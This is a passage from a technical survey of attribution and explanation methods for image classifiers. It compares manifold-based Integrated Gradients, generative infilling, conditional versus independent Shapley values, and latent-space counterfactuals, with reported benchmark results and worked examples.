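The sum is the drop in score that the attribution predicts when ξ is subtracted from the image, and the second part is the actual drop. One suggested choice of ξ is the difference between the image and a noisy version of the baseline. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution that a small change to the image can cause, max ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖ over all δ of length at most r. Lower values are better for both measures.

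| Method | Pets: infidelity | Pets: sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity | Flowers: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (straight path) | 7.65 | 0.87 | 15.26 | 0.74 |
| Blur IG (path from a blurred to a sharp image) | 6.41 | 0.75 | 12.19 | 0.67 |
| Smooth IG (average over noisy copies) | 4.30 | 0.42 | 9.81 | 0.38 |
| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 1.86 | 0.17 | 3.46 | 0.21 |

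The differences are large and consistent, but infidelity is an awkward measure for path attributions. The formula treats an attribution as a rate of change per unit of brightness, whereas a path attribution has already been multiplied by the change in brightness. Suppose the score is x₁, the first pixel has the value 0.5, and the baseline is black (0). Integrated Gradients correctly gives the pixel a credit of 0.5. Turning the pixel black means ξ₁ = 0.5, so the predicted drop is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while the actual drop is 0.5. The correct attribution therefore has an infidelity of 0.0625. All four methods in the table have this problem, so it does not obviously favour the geodesic, but a lower value need not mean a more accurate explanation.

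The low sensitivity may instead come from the encoder. An encoder tends to discard small amounts of noise, so the codes of x and x + δ may be almost the same, and any attribution computed from the codes will then be stable. Zaher and colleagues describe this denoising as a source of robustness. Straight paths in the latent space would benefit from the same denoising, but Zaher and colleagues only show pictures of attributions from such paths and leave them out of the measurements. In one of the pictures, the attributions from the straight latent path and the geodesic look alike, which they explain by low curvature. Since Shao and colleagues had found very little curvature in the learned manifolds of faces and house numbers, the geodesic may add little to a straight latent path.

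Zaher and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could manipulate the explanations. The attack makes a faint change to an image so that its Integrated Gradients map resembles that of a different image, while the classifier's output stays the same. They compared the maps before and after the attack using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. On Oxford Pets with a ResNet-18 classifier, the similarity was 0.48 for Integrated Gradients, 0.69 for Smooth IG and 0.91 for the geodesic. However, the attacker optimized the change against the straight path, so the experiment did not test the geodesic against an attack designed for it. They acknowledge that such attacks may exist.

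### Other paths and other baselines

Enhanced Integrated Gradients, an earlier method from genomics, avoids the computation needed to find geodesics. Zaher and colleagues describe it as using a straight line between two latent codes. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, describe a version that moves between neighbouring data points by the shortest route.

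**Tangentially aligned baselines.** The method of Simpson and colleagues, mentioned earlier, keeps the straight line and changes only the baseline.

**Guided paths.** *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the classifier. At each step, it moves only the pixels whose partial derivatives are smallest in absolute value, for example the lowest 10%, towards their final values. This keeps large, erratic gradients from adding up on irrelevant pixels, but an image in which only some pixels have reached their final values may not resemble any training image. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the guided path in the latent space of a pretrained VAE and decodes it into images.

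**Geodesics from the classifier.** Salek and Enguehard compute shortest paths using the classifier, without a generative model. They measure the length of a step by how much it changes the classifier's score, so the shortest path avoids needless rises and falls in the score. One motivation is that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, like Input × Gradient, always assigns black pixels zero attribution. In one photograph, black jets therefore appeared unimportant to their own classification.

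Salek and Enguehard tested an approximate version on 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. They masked increasing shares of the highest-ranked pixels and measured the drop in the predicted probability. The summary score was 0.27 for their method, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for a random ranking. Each image took about 840 seconds instead of one. They reported no confidence intervals, but if the gain is real, it shows that a different path can help without following a data manifold.

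Their theoretical justification is weaker. They propose that the absolute values of the attributions should add up to the absolute change in score, so that positive and negative attributions never cancel. They state a theorem that a path meets this condition exactly when it is a geodesic of their metric. The score 3x₁ − 2x₂ is a counterexample. It changes by 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and every path gives the attributions (3, −2), whose absolute values add up to 5. The straight line is a geodesic because the score rises steadily along it, yet it fails the condition. The cancellation also accurately describes this classifier, which adds one pixel and subtracts the other.

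**Transport flows.** Zhang and colleagues use a generative model called a flow, which learns a velocity for every image and time so that random noise gradually turns into realistic images. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards to get a noise image, use that as the baseline, and integrate the classifier's gradient along the forward path. The intermediate images are mixtures of noise and picture, so most of the path lies off the data manifold. They instead justify the path on the grounds that the flow approximates the most efficient way of turning the distribution of noise into the distribution of images. After a second round of training that made the paths more efficient, attributions were more consistent across training runs of the flow, with the structural similarity between maps rising from 0.716 to 0.911.

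### Separating the baseline from the path

Transport flows differ from ordinary Integrated Gradients in two ways, since they replace the black baseline with noise and the straight line with a curve. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two by writing any path as a straight line plus a detour,

x(t) = (1 − t)x̄ + t x + r(t), where r(0) = r(1) = 0.

For a given image x, the baseline x̄ determines the sum of the attributions, which must equal f(x) − f(x̄). Replacing the straight line between x̄ and x with a path on the manifold doesn't change this sum, so it can only redistribute attribution among pixels. If the score is a sum of functions of single pixels, every path gives the same attributions. The choice of path matters only when the effect of one pixel depends on another, as in x₁x₂.

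The type of path also determines which pixels can receive credit. On a guided path, each pixel's value moves only toward its final value, so a pixel with the same value at both ends gets zero credit. On an unrestricted curve, that pixel's value can change and then return, like the third pixel's on the toy sheet, so the pixel may receive credit.

For transport flows, the path should ideally be a straight line. Quadratic optimal transport pairs each noise image with a realistic image so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. It then moves each noise image to its partner along the path x(t) that minimizes ∫₀¹ ‖x′(t)‖² dt. This integral is at least ‖x − x̄‖², and only a straight line at constant speed attains that minimum. With exact transport, the method is therefore Integrated Gradients with a specially matched baseline. Zhang and colleagues state this,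 and their learned paths were only 2.3% longer than straight lines on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% longer on photographs of faces.

Researchers often use deletion and insertion scores to test whether a curved path or a matched baseline helps in practice. Deletion starts from the full image and replaces its pixels with an uninformative colour, in order of attribution, highest first. The score is the area under the curve that plots the classifier's probability for the original class against the fraction of pixels replaced. If the probability is 0.9 at the start, 0.3 after half the pixels and 0.1 at the end, with straight lines in between, the score is 0.4. A lower score is better, because removing the most important pixels should reduce the probability quickly. Insertion starts from an image of the uninformative colour and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. Both scores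 rely on partly erased images, which are themselves unrealistic.

Zhang and colleagues compared the flow path with a straight line between the same two endpoints on some CIFAR-10 images. The straight line had slightly better deletion scores, and the flow path had slightly better insertion scores.

### Flows against random noise

Kavak and Wachinger ran a much larger comparison on ImageNet, Oxford Pets and the 102 kinds of flowers, using between 1,000 and 1,480 images from each. They explained two classifiers per dataset, a convolutional network and a Transformer, which gave six settings. Their paths came from two pretrained generators, a flow called PixelDiT and a diffusion model. For each generator, they simplified the method one step at a time:

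1. Use the generator's full path from a noise image to the photograph.
2. Keep the same noise image but connect it to the photograph with a straight line.
3. Shuffle the noise images, so that each photograph gets one that the generator had matched to a different photograph.
4. Drop the generator and draw fresh Gaussian noise for each photograph, clipped to the range of valid pixel values.

They also averaged the attributions from 16 independent noise baselines. The table gives the average of each metric over the six settings. One of them, monotonicity correlation, is a rank correlation that measures whether groups of pixels with larger attributions matter more to the prediction.

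| Baseline and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight | 0.2636 | 0.2769 | 0.2027 |
| Diffusion noise, generated path | 0.1555 | 0.3203 | 0.2311 |
| Diffusion noise, straight | 0.1367 | 0.3335 | 0.2296 |
| Flow noise, generated path | 0.1364 | 0.3351 | 0.2768 |
| Flow noise, straight | 0.1370 | 0.3328 | 0.2414 |
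| Shuffled flow noise, straight | 0.1253 | 0.3415 | 0.2508 |
| One random baseline, straight | 0.1269 | 0.3474 | 0.2449 |
| 16 random baselines, straight | 0.0901 | 0.4578 | 0.3583 |

Replacing the black baseline with the flow's noise image, while keeping the path straight, lowered the deletion score by 0.1266. Following the flow's curved path instead lowered it by only another 0.0006. For the diffusion model, following the generated path made the score worse. Shuffling the noise images so that they no longer matched their photographs improved the deletion score for both generators in all six settings.

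Part of the gain over black baselines comes from the test. Kavak and Wachinger replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, a medium tone close to the average of their Gaussian noise. An attribution that compares a photograph with medium grey will predict the effect of turning pixels medium grey better than one that compares it with black. This does not affect the comparison between generated paths and random noise, because all of those paths start from noise.

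They used nine measures: five of faithfulness, three of whether the attributions fall on the object, and one of whether the map changes with the class being explained. With one random baseline and a straight line, the average was better than the flow's on seven measures and the diffusion model's on all nine. The version with 16 baselines ranked first on seven measures among the 15 methods tested.

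The flow did better on monotonicity correlation. Its generated path beat the straight line with the same endpoints in all six settings, and it beat a single random baseline in four. Across all measures and settings, 48 statistical tests compared the flow's path with its own straight line. Of these, 13 favoured the generated path, 10 favoured the straight line and 25 detected no difference. This supports the conclusion that the curve brings no consistent benefit, but it does not show that straight lines are better. For the diffusion model, 33 tests favoured the straight line and three favoured the generated path.

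The score of 0.0901 came from 16 baselines, which require 16 times as many gradients as one path. For a fair comparison, Kavak and Wachinger used the same number of gradients for 16 different paths from a single noise baseline, letting each pixel advance at its own random pace. The deletion score was 0.0989, compared with 0.1269 for one straight line, so averaging over paths alone gives most of the improvement. Nine coarser paths of this kind, which together use about as many gradients as a single line, scored 0.1144 on deletion. They also did better than the line on insertion, but worse on the other seven measures. Bent paths can therefore improve these two scores without coming from a model of realistic images.

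These results weaken the case for transport flows and diffusion paths. They are less informative about paths on a manifold, because a path that starts from noise, curved or straight, spends most of its length far from realistic images. Still, some of the best scores came from straight lines through noisy images, which counts somewhat against the argument for staying on the manifold.

Kavak and Wachinger did not test geodesics or guided paths in a VAE's latent space, and they left out infidelity and maximum sensitivity, so their results can't be compared directly with those for Manifold Integrated Gradients. Zaher and colleagues used black or white baselines for both the geodesic and the straight path, so a change of baseline is a less likely explanation for their gains. The autoencoder, which filters both endpoints, is a more likely confounding factor. Testing this would require three paths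 between the same pair of decoded images: a straight line in pixel space, a decoded straight line in latent space, and the geodesic.

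## Removing features without leaving the manifold

Integrated Gradients changes an image gradually, but many other attribution methods hide part of the image and measure how far the classifier's score falls. Deletion scores, which researchers use to test attributions, work the same way. Because a classifier needs a value for every pixel, a method that hides a duck's head has to put something in its place, and the score then depends on the replacement as well as on the missing head.

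### What to put in the gap

Explanation methods usually fill the gap in one of these ways:

- Blanking replaces the hidden pixels with a plain colour, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
- Splicing copies the same pixels from another image in the dataset. Each value is then realistic, but the whole may not be, as when the top of a 7 sits above the bottom of a 3.
- Generative infilling uses a model trained on real images to produce pixels that fit the visible ones.

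Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, ask what the classifier would predict if it could not see the hidden region. Their answer is its average prediction over all the realistic ways to fill that region, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the image. Suppose the hidden region of a photograph contains a duck's head with probability 0.8 and a goose's head with probability 0.2. If the classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 for the first completed picture and 0.1 for the second, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the region were filled with grey instead, the prediction would also reflect how the network responds to grey rectangles.

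Their method, FIDO, looks for a small set of pixels from which the classifier can still recognize the object:

1. Give every pixel a probability of staying visible, initially 0.5.
2. Draw random masks from these probabilities and fill the hidden pixels.
3. Adjust the probabilities to raise the score of the class while keeping as few original pixels as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 batches, then use the probabilities as the attribution.

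Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six ways of filling the gap on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They drew a box around the highlighted pixels and scored it in two ways. The localization error is the share of images in which this box overlaps too little with the box a person drew around the object. The saliency metric crops the image to the box, enlarges the crop and computes ln(area) − ln(probability of the class), where the area is the crop's share of the image, raised to 0.05 if it is smaller. Lower values are better, and they come from small crops that the classifier still recognizes.

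| Fill | Localization error (lower is better) | Saliency metric (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Fixed box in the centre, no attribution | 46.9% | 0.414 |

The GAN produced the most realistic fills and ranked first on the saliency metric but last on localization. Chang and colleagues explain that people draw boxes around whole objects, while a classifier may need only a part. The last row supports this explanation, since a fixed box that ignores both the image and the classifier had a lower localization error than five of the six fills. However, the fixed box also beat every fill except the GAN on the saliency metric.

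In another test, they removed pixels in order of attribution and counted how many it took to suppress the score. The GAN's attributions needed the fewest, but they had an advantage because the test also used the GAN to fill in the removed pixels. The VAE and the local average also beat the three kinds of blanking, which is more telling.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) added a generative infilling model to three existing attribution methods. All three then scored better on localization, deletion and saliency metrics, for photographs of objects (ImageNet) and scenes (Places365).

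Good infilling can also hide which features the classifier uses. When Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images, the classifier gave the correct class the highest probability after the VAE or the GAN had filled the gaps, which they took as a sign of good infilling. But if the generator redraws a duck's bill from the rest of the duck, the score barely falls and the bill appears unimportant, even if the classifier relied on it.

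### Shapley values

Hiding one region at a time also misses features that can stand in for each other. If a classifier can recognize a dog from either eye, hiding one eye changes nothing, so both eyes get a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by revealing the features one at a time in every possible order. Let v(S) be the classifier's score when only the features in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

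φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (D − |S| − 1)! / D! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S appear before i. In the example of the two eyes, each eye raises the score from 0 to 1 when it appears first and adds nothing when it appears second, so each gets 0.5. The Shapley values always add up to f(x) minus the score with everything hidden.

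An image of 784 pixels has about 10^236 such sets, so in practice programs sample random orders. Researchers also have to choose v, because the formula does not say what a hidden feature is. The two main choices both average over possible values of the hidden features:

- The independent version takes the hidden values from a random image in the dataset, regardless of what is visible: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_H)], where x_S stands for the visible values and X_H for the random hidden ones.
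- The conditional version takes them only from images that share the visible values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The independent version is therefore a form of splicing, while the conditional one is the ideal that generative infilling approximates. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, which pixels are not. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the original theory behind SHAP used the conditional version, but its software approximated it with the independent one.

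### Two ways to compute the conditional version

With only a few yes-or-no features, we can estimate the conditional version by averaging the scores of all data points that match the visible values. This fails for images, since hardly any two share even a few dozen pixel values exactly. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes two ways to train a network to do the averaging.

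The first uses a VAE with an extra encoder:

1. The ordinary encoder and the decoder learn from complete images.
2. A masked encoder receives only the visible pixels, with the value −1 marking each hidden one. Training penalizes the KL divergence between its cloud of codes and the ordinary encoder's cloud for the complete image.
3. To estimate v(S), the method draws codes from the masked encoder, decodes them and averages the classifier's scores for the decoded images.

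If the visible strokes could belong to a 3 or an 8, the masked encoder's distribution should cover codes for both digits. But Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) object in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that the decoded images may not preserve the visible pixels. The estimate then includes the classifier's response to the VAE's blur. Pasting the original pixels back would solve this but could leave visible seams.

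The second way estimates the conditional v(S) without generating images. A network g receives the visible pixels x_S and learns to predict the classifier's score f(x) for the complete image by minimizing the average of (f(x) − g(x_S))². Minimizing squared error produces averages, which blurs the images from a VAE's decoder but is useful here, because the average score of all images that fit the visible pixels is exactly v(S).

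Frye and colleagues used this squared error to compare the methods on held-out data:

| Dataset | Independent draws | Masked VAE | Supervised network | Exact conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (ten yes-or-no features) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone measurements | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

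No method can reach zero error, because the visible features don't fully determine the score. On the drug data, the exact average gives the unavoidable part of the error. Subtracting that part leaves 0.0198 for independent draws, 0.0100 for the VAE and 0.0005 for the supervised network. Because the measure assumes that the conditional version is the right one, this comparison can only show which method computes it best.

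The supervised network needed about a tenth as many classifier evaluations as the VAE for the same precision. But each new classifier needs its own g, while one VAE works for every classifier trained on the same data.

Yeh and colleagues also found a theoretical flaw in the supervised method. With a finite training set, the g that minimizes the training error averages f over only the training examples that match the visible values exactly. If all of an example's feature values are unique in the dataset, as is likely with continuous measurements, the example matches only itself, so g returns f(x) as soon as any feature is visible. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same Shapley value. The problem is less extreme for images, because many share the value of a single pixel, but a few dozen visible pixels may still match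 only one image. A network avoids this flaw only if it generalizes instead of memorizing. Frye and colleagues' networks had low errors on held-out data, which suggests that they generalized.

### What conditional draws change

Frye and colleagues tested both versions on 10,000 generated data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy copies of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite number. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to those five features. With the independent version, a quarter of the explanations failed this test when the noise was lowest and two thirds failed when it was highest, because splicing a point whose features are near 0 with one whose features are near 1 creates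 a new outlier. The conditional version failed far less often.

A second experiment shows the same problem as the lending example in a neural network. Frye and colleagues trained the network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when someone's recorded sex changed. The new and old networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. The independent version gave sex a value of zero for the new network, while the conditional version explained the two networks similarly.

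An experiment on the drug data compared the Shapley values with the effect of retraining. The task was to predict whether someone had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. The experiment involved training a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measuring how much accuracy each feature added on average. The conditional Shapley values for the original model agreed with these gains. This supports reading conditional values as a measure of how informative a feature is about the outcome, at least when the model is accurate.

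The evidence on images is weaker. For a classifier of MNIST digits, the conditional maps showed clear pen strokes and a few important places beside them, while the independent maps were faint and diffuse. Preferring the conditional maps for this reason is a judgement of plausibility. The independent version also got most of its attributions from sets in which nearly all pixels were visible, which is more informative. With fewer visible pixels, the spliced images were too unlike digits for the classifier to make sensible predictions.

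### Credit for a feature the classifier never uses

Janzing and colleagues gave a two-feature example that is the main objection to the conditional version. The classifier is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. To explain the score at (1, 1), we need v for four sets:

| Visible features | Independent v | Conditional v |
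|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is visible. The independent version then draws x₁ at random, which gives an average score of 0.5. The conditional version infers that x₁ must also be 1. There are two orders in which to reveal the features, so

- the independent values are φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 and φ₂ = ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0;
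- the conditional values are φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25 and φ₂ = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25.

The conditional version gives half the credit to a feature that the classifier never uses. The effect grows with the number of correlated features. If 100 pixels always had the same value and the classifier used only one of them, each would get 0.005, and 99% of the credit would go to unused pixels. Neighbouring pixels in photographs often have nearly identical values.

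### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the independent version on causal grounds. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. The real properties may influence each other in unknown ways, but only the entered numbers cause the output. If we observe that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is 1 too, but entering 1 for x₂ doesn't change x₁. An explanation of the program should describe the effect of entering values, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution. This argument requires no knowledge of how the features are related in the world.

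They tested both versions on linear models, including some trained on movement data from smartphones, and the independent version was more accurate. They defined the correct attribution as each feature's weight times its distance from the feature's average. The independent version computes this same quantity for a linear model, so the result follows from the definition, just as the squared error used by Frye and colleagues favours the conditional version. Linear models also behave predictably on unrealistic inputs, so these tests could not reveal the independent version's main weakness.

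A small extension of the two-feature example exposes that weakness. Suppose a neural network gives the correct scores for the inputs that occur, f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. Let its scores for the inputs that never occur be f(1, 0) = b and f(0, 1) = a. The independent values at (1, 1) are then

φ₁ = ¼(1 + b − a) and φ₂ = ¼(1 + a − b).

For f = x₁, b is 1 and a is 0, which gives 0.5 and 0 as before. For 3x₁ − 2x₂, b is 3 and a is −2, which gives 1.5 and −1. The difference between the two features' values comes entirely from a and b, which no training image determines. Both conditional values are 0.25 in every case. Frye and colleagues conclude that independent draws are not a controlled way to study a complex network, because they measure the network's behaviour on inputs where that behaviour may be arbitrary.

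Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. According to Yeh and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends choosing a version based on the application. In the lending example, a refused applicant needs to know which entries affected the decision. The independent version works for this, as long as the model behaves sensibly when one entry changes and the others don't. A biologist may instead use a model to find genes related to a disease. If two genes always vary together and the model uses only one of them, that may be an accident of training, and crediting only that gene would be misleading.

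Both versions have problems when applied to image classifiers. Splicing pixels almost always produces an unrealistic image, so the independent version depends heavily on the network's arbitrary behaviour on such images. The conditional version may spread credit over regions the network ignores, because pixels are so strongly correlated.

### Compromises

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the hidden features independently but discards every combination that falls outside a chosen region Z around the data. The value function is the average score of the remaining combinations. One can define Z by training a classifier to recognize unrealistic inputs or by using a VAE to estimate where the probability density exceeds a threshold.

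In one experiment, the model was f = x₁, and the features x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.85. The model doesn't use x₂, so x₂ should never get the larger attribution. The independent version gave x₂ the larger attribution for none of the 500 test points, ManifoldShap for 4% and the conditional version for more than 30%. Taufiq and colleagues then added 5x₂ to the model's output outside a region that contained 99.9% of the data. After this change, the independent version gave x₂ the larger attribution for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

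Another experiment tried to hide racial bias in a model applied to COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants. The model used only race for realistic inputs, but switched to two invented columns correlated with race for inputs outside Z. The independent and conditional versions both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. However, ManifoldShap could not encounter the altered behaviour, because the same region Z determined where the model changed its behaviour and where ManifoldShap evaluated it. A real attacker's boundary would not match the explainer's so closely.

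ManifoldShap helps less when the data are confined to a thin set. In the example with two equal features, suppose only x₂ = 1 is visible. An independent draw of x₁ gives (0, 1) or (1, 1), and ManifoldShap discards the first because it never occurs. The value is therefore 1, as in the conditional version, and the attributions are again 0.25 and 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this failure, and in their experiments ManifoldShap behaved much like the conditional version at a correlation of 0.99. They also showed that with 500 features, each pair correlated at 0.9, it still ranked the correct one first for more than 80% of the points. But those data vary in all 500 dimensions, unlike images under the manifold hypothesis. Almost every splice of two photographs would fall outside Z, so ManifoldShap would discard nearly all of its samples and lose most of its advantage over the conditional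 version.

Yeh and colleagues keep unrealistic combinations but give them little weight. They fill the hidden features from a baseline x̄ and multiply the score by the probability density p of the result:

v(S) = f(x_S, x̄_H) · p(x_S, x̄_H).

They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of conditions, one of which limits how much the value function can change when the model changes only where data are rare. To estimate p, they train a network to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones. On a version of the census task, they altered a biased model so that it responded to sex in the opposite way on unrealistic inputs but still made the same predictions for over 99% of people. The attribution for sex fell only slightly with their value function, fell by more than half with the conditional one, and became negative with the independent one. However, for the supervised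 form of the conditional value function, they had to alter the network g, which an attacker may not control.

The drawback is that the Shapley values now explain f × p instead of f. Taufiq and colleagues show how misleading this can be with f = exp(x₁²/2) and two independent standard normal features. The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels in the product and x₂ gets all the credit, even though the model does not use it.

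The same problem appears in Yeh and colleagues' results for photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Their method had the best deletion score (lower is better) for the product f × p, at 0.207, compared with 0.270 for a plain baseline and 0.348 for the conditional version. For the classifier's own score f, the plain baseline was best at 0.504, followed by their method at 0.549 and the conditional version at 0.556. They used only 50 images, and deletion tests that blank pixels favour an attribution based on blanking. Their method also needed less training time, with 74 seconds for the network that estimates p compared with 2,976 seconds for g.

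In a 2022 paper, Vu, Mai and Thai introduced EMaP for methods that explain a prediction by sampling slightly changed inputs. EMaP instead moves data points at right angles to the manifold, which they argue best preserves the shape of the dataset. For example, if two points on a line are 1 unit apart, moving each by 0.1 along the line can change the distance between them by 0.2, but moving each by 0.1 at right angles to the line changes it by at most √(1 + 0.2²) − 1, or about 0.02. They report that EMaP improved existing explanation methods and helped them resist an attack based on unrealistic inputs. But preserving the dataset's shape does not necessarily keep the points where the classifier was trained. If, as the argument for staying on the manifold holds, training leaves the classifier's response in normal directions undetermined, EMaP's samples measure that undetermined response.

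### Training the classifier on missing parts

A developer can add altered inputs to the training data instead of making the altered inputs resemble that data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) developed this approach for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reject the common complaint that, when a score falls, we can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused it, because for one fixed model, replacing the features caused the fall. They object to unfamiliar inputs instead because people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, while the model's response to such inputs depends largely on design choices and the random starting weights.

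One example is a network that classifies single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a method replaces the word with a "mask" symbol and compares the network's scores before and after. The symbol never appeared in training, so the network has learned nothing about it, yet every explanation depends on the network's score for it.

Hase and colleagues double each training batch by adding a copy of each text with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. On six datasets, this made the networks much more robust to missing words but lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The training needs no generative model, so it avoids the risk that a decoder blurs the input or leaves out a kind of variation.

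This approach also weakens the two-feature objection. A classifier trained with missing inputs learns to use x₂ when x₁ is hidden, because x₂ predicts the label perfectly. At (1, 1), its score is 1 if either feature is visible and 0.5 if neither is, so each feature gets 0.25. These are the conditional values, but they now describe how the classifier itself handles partial inputs. For images, training would have to include the same kinds of gaps that the explanation method later creates. The explanation would also describe only the retrained classifier, as with training for aligned gradients.

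## Counterfactual images from a generative model

Attribution methods score the pixels already in an image, so they can't reveal some of the features a classifier relies on. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which all circles are twice as large as the squares. A classifier trained on it may use size instead of shape to tell them apart. An attribution map would highlight the object in either case, but a counterfactual would reveal the reliance on size by showing an enlarged square.

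### Why the smallest change is noise

Wachter and colleagues look for a counterfactual x′ that minimizes

ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ d(x′, x).

The loss ℓ is small when the classifier assigns x′ to the target class y, d is a distance, and λ sets how important it is for x′ to stay close to the original x.

To first order, the shortest change that raises a score f by c is c∇f/‖∇f‖², which has length c/‖∇f‖. Suppose the derivative is 0.05 or −0.05 at each of an image's 784 pixels. The gradient then has length 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, so the shortest change that raises the score by 1 has length 0.71. Each pixel changes by only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too faint to see, but together the 784 changes raise the score by 1.

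The shortest change also looks like noise because it has the same direction as the gradient. For the digits generated by Bordt and colleagues, about 90% of the gradient's squared length was normal to the manifold, so the same would be true of the shortest change.

*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples only by their probability density among real images. Both must lie within a distance δ of the original image, and the classifier must give the target class the highest probability. A counterfactual must also have a density of at least ε, while an adversarial example has a density of at most ε. Nobody knows the density of real images, so Vaeth and colleagues substitute that of a generative model, which means that whether an image counts as an explanation depends on a second network as well as the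 classifier.

### Searching over latent codes

Instead of changing pixels, one can change the latent code z and decode the result. The search then minimizes

ℓ(f(g(z)), y) + λ d(g(z), x).

Joshi and colleagues proposed REVISE in 2019, which does this with a VAE. Dombrowski and colleagues drop the distance term. They start from the code of the original image, follow the gradient until the classifier's probability for the target class passes a threshold such as 0.99, and decode the final code.

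Three steps show how the image moves during such a search:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(z)) with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f.
2. A step of size η therefore changes the code by ηJᵀ∇f.
3. The decoder multiplies this change by J, so the image moves by ηJJᵀ∇f.

For the toy decoder g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²) at z = (1, 0), the matrix JJᵀ has rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 4). It maps the gradient (0, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 4), which is tangent to the sheet. It maps the normal vector (−2, 0, 1) to zero. With η = 0.1, the code moves to (1.2, 0) and the new image is (1.2, 0, 1.44). Adding 0.1 × (2, 0, 4) to the old image would have given (1.2, 0, 1.4), which is slightly off the sheet. Decoding the new code avoids this error, so every image in the search lies on the learned manifold.

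The projector P also removes normal vectors, but it would have turned (0, 0, 1) into (0.4, 0, 0.8), a fifth of the length that JJᵀ gives. The singular value decomposition of J gives JJᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so the search multiplies each tangent component by the square of its singular value. This can change which feature dominates the counterfactual. For example, the score 2x₂ + x₃ has the gradient (0, 2, 1), whose tangent part has length 2 along the second pixel and 0.89 along the direction (1, 0, 2). A latent step moves the image along these directions by amounts proportional to 2 and 4.47. The viewer would mostly see the change that affects the classifier less, because the decoder amplifies that change more.

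### Flows and other generators

A normalizing flow has k = D, so J can produce every direction, including those normal to the data manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues show that latent search still suppresses the normal directions. They assume that real images fill a layer of small thickness δ around a manifold. A flow matches such data by shrinking the directions across the layer, so J's singular values in those directions are of order δ. JJᵀ therefore multiplies the normal part of the gradient by about δ², or 0.0001 if δ = 0.01. Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that this factor goes to zero with δ when the flow's distribution is close enough to the data's.

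A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs. It assumes that the decoder can produce every image on the data manifold, which real decoders cannot do.

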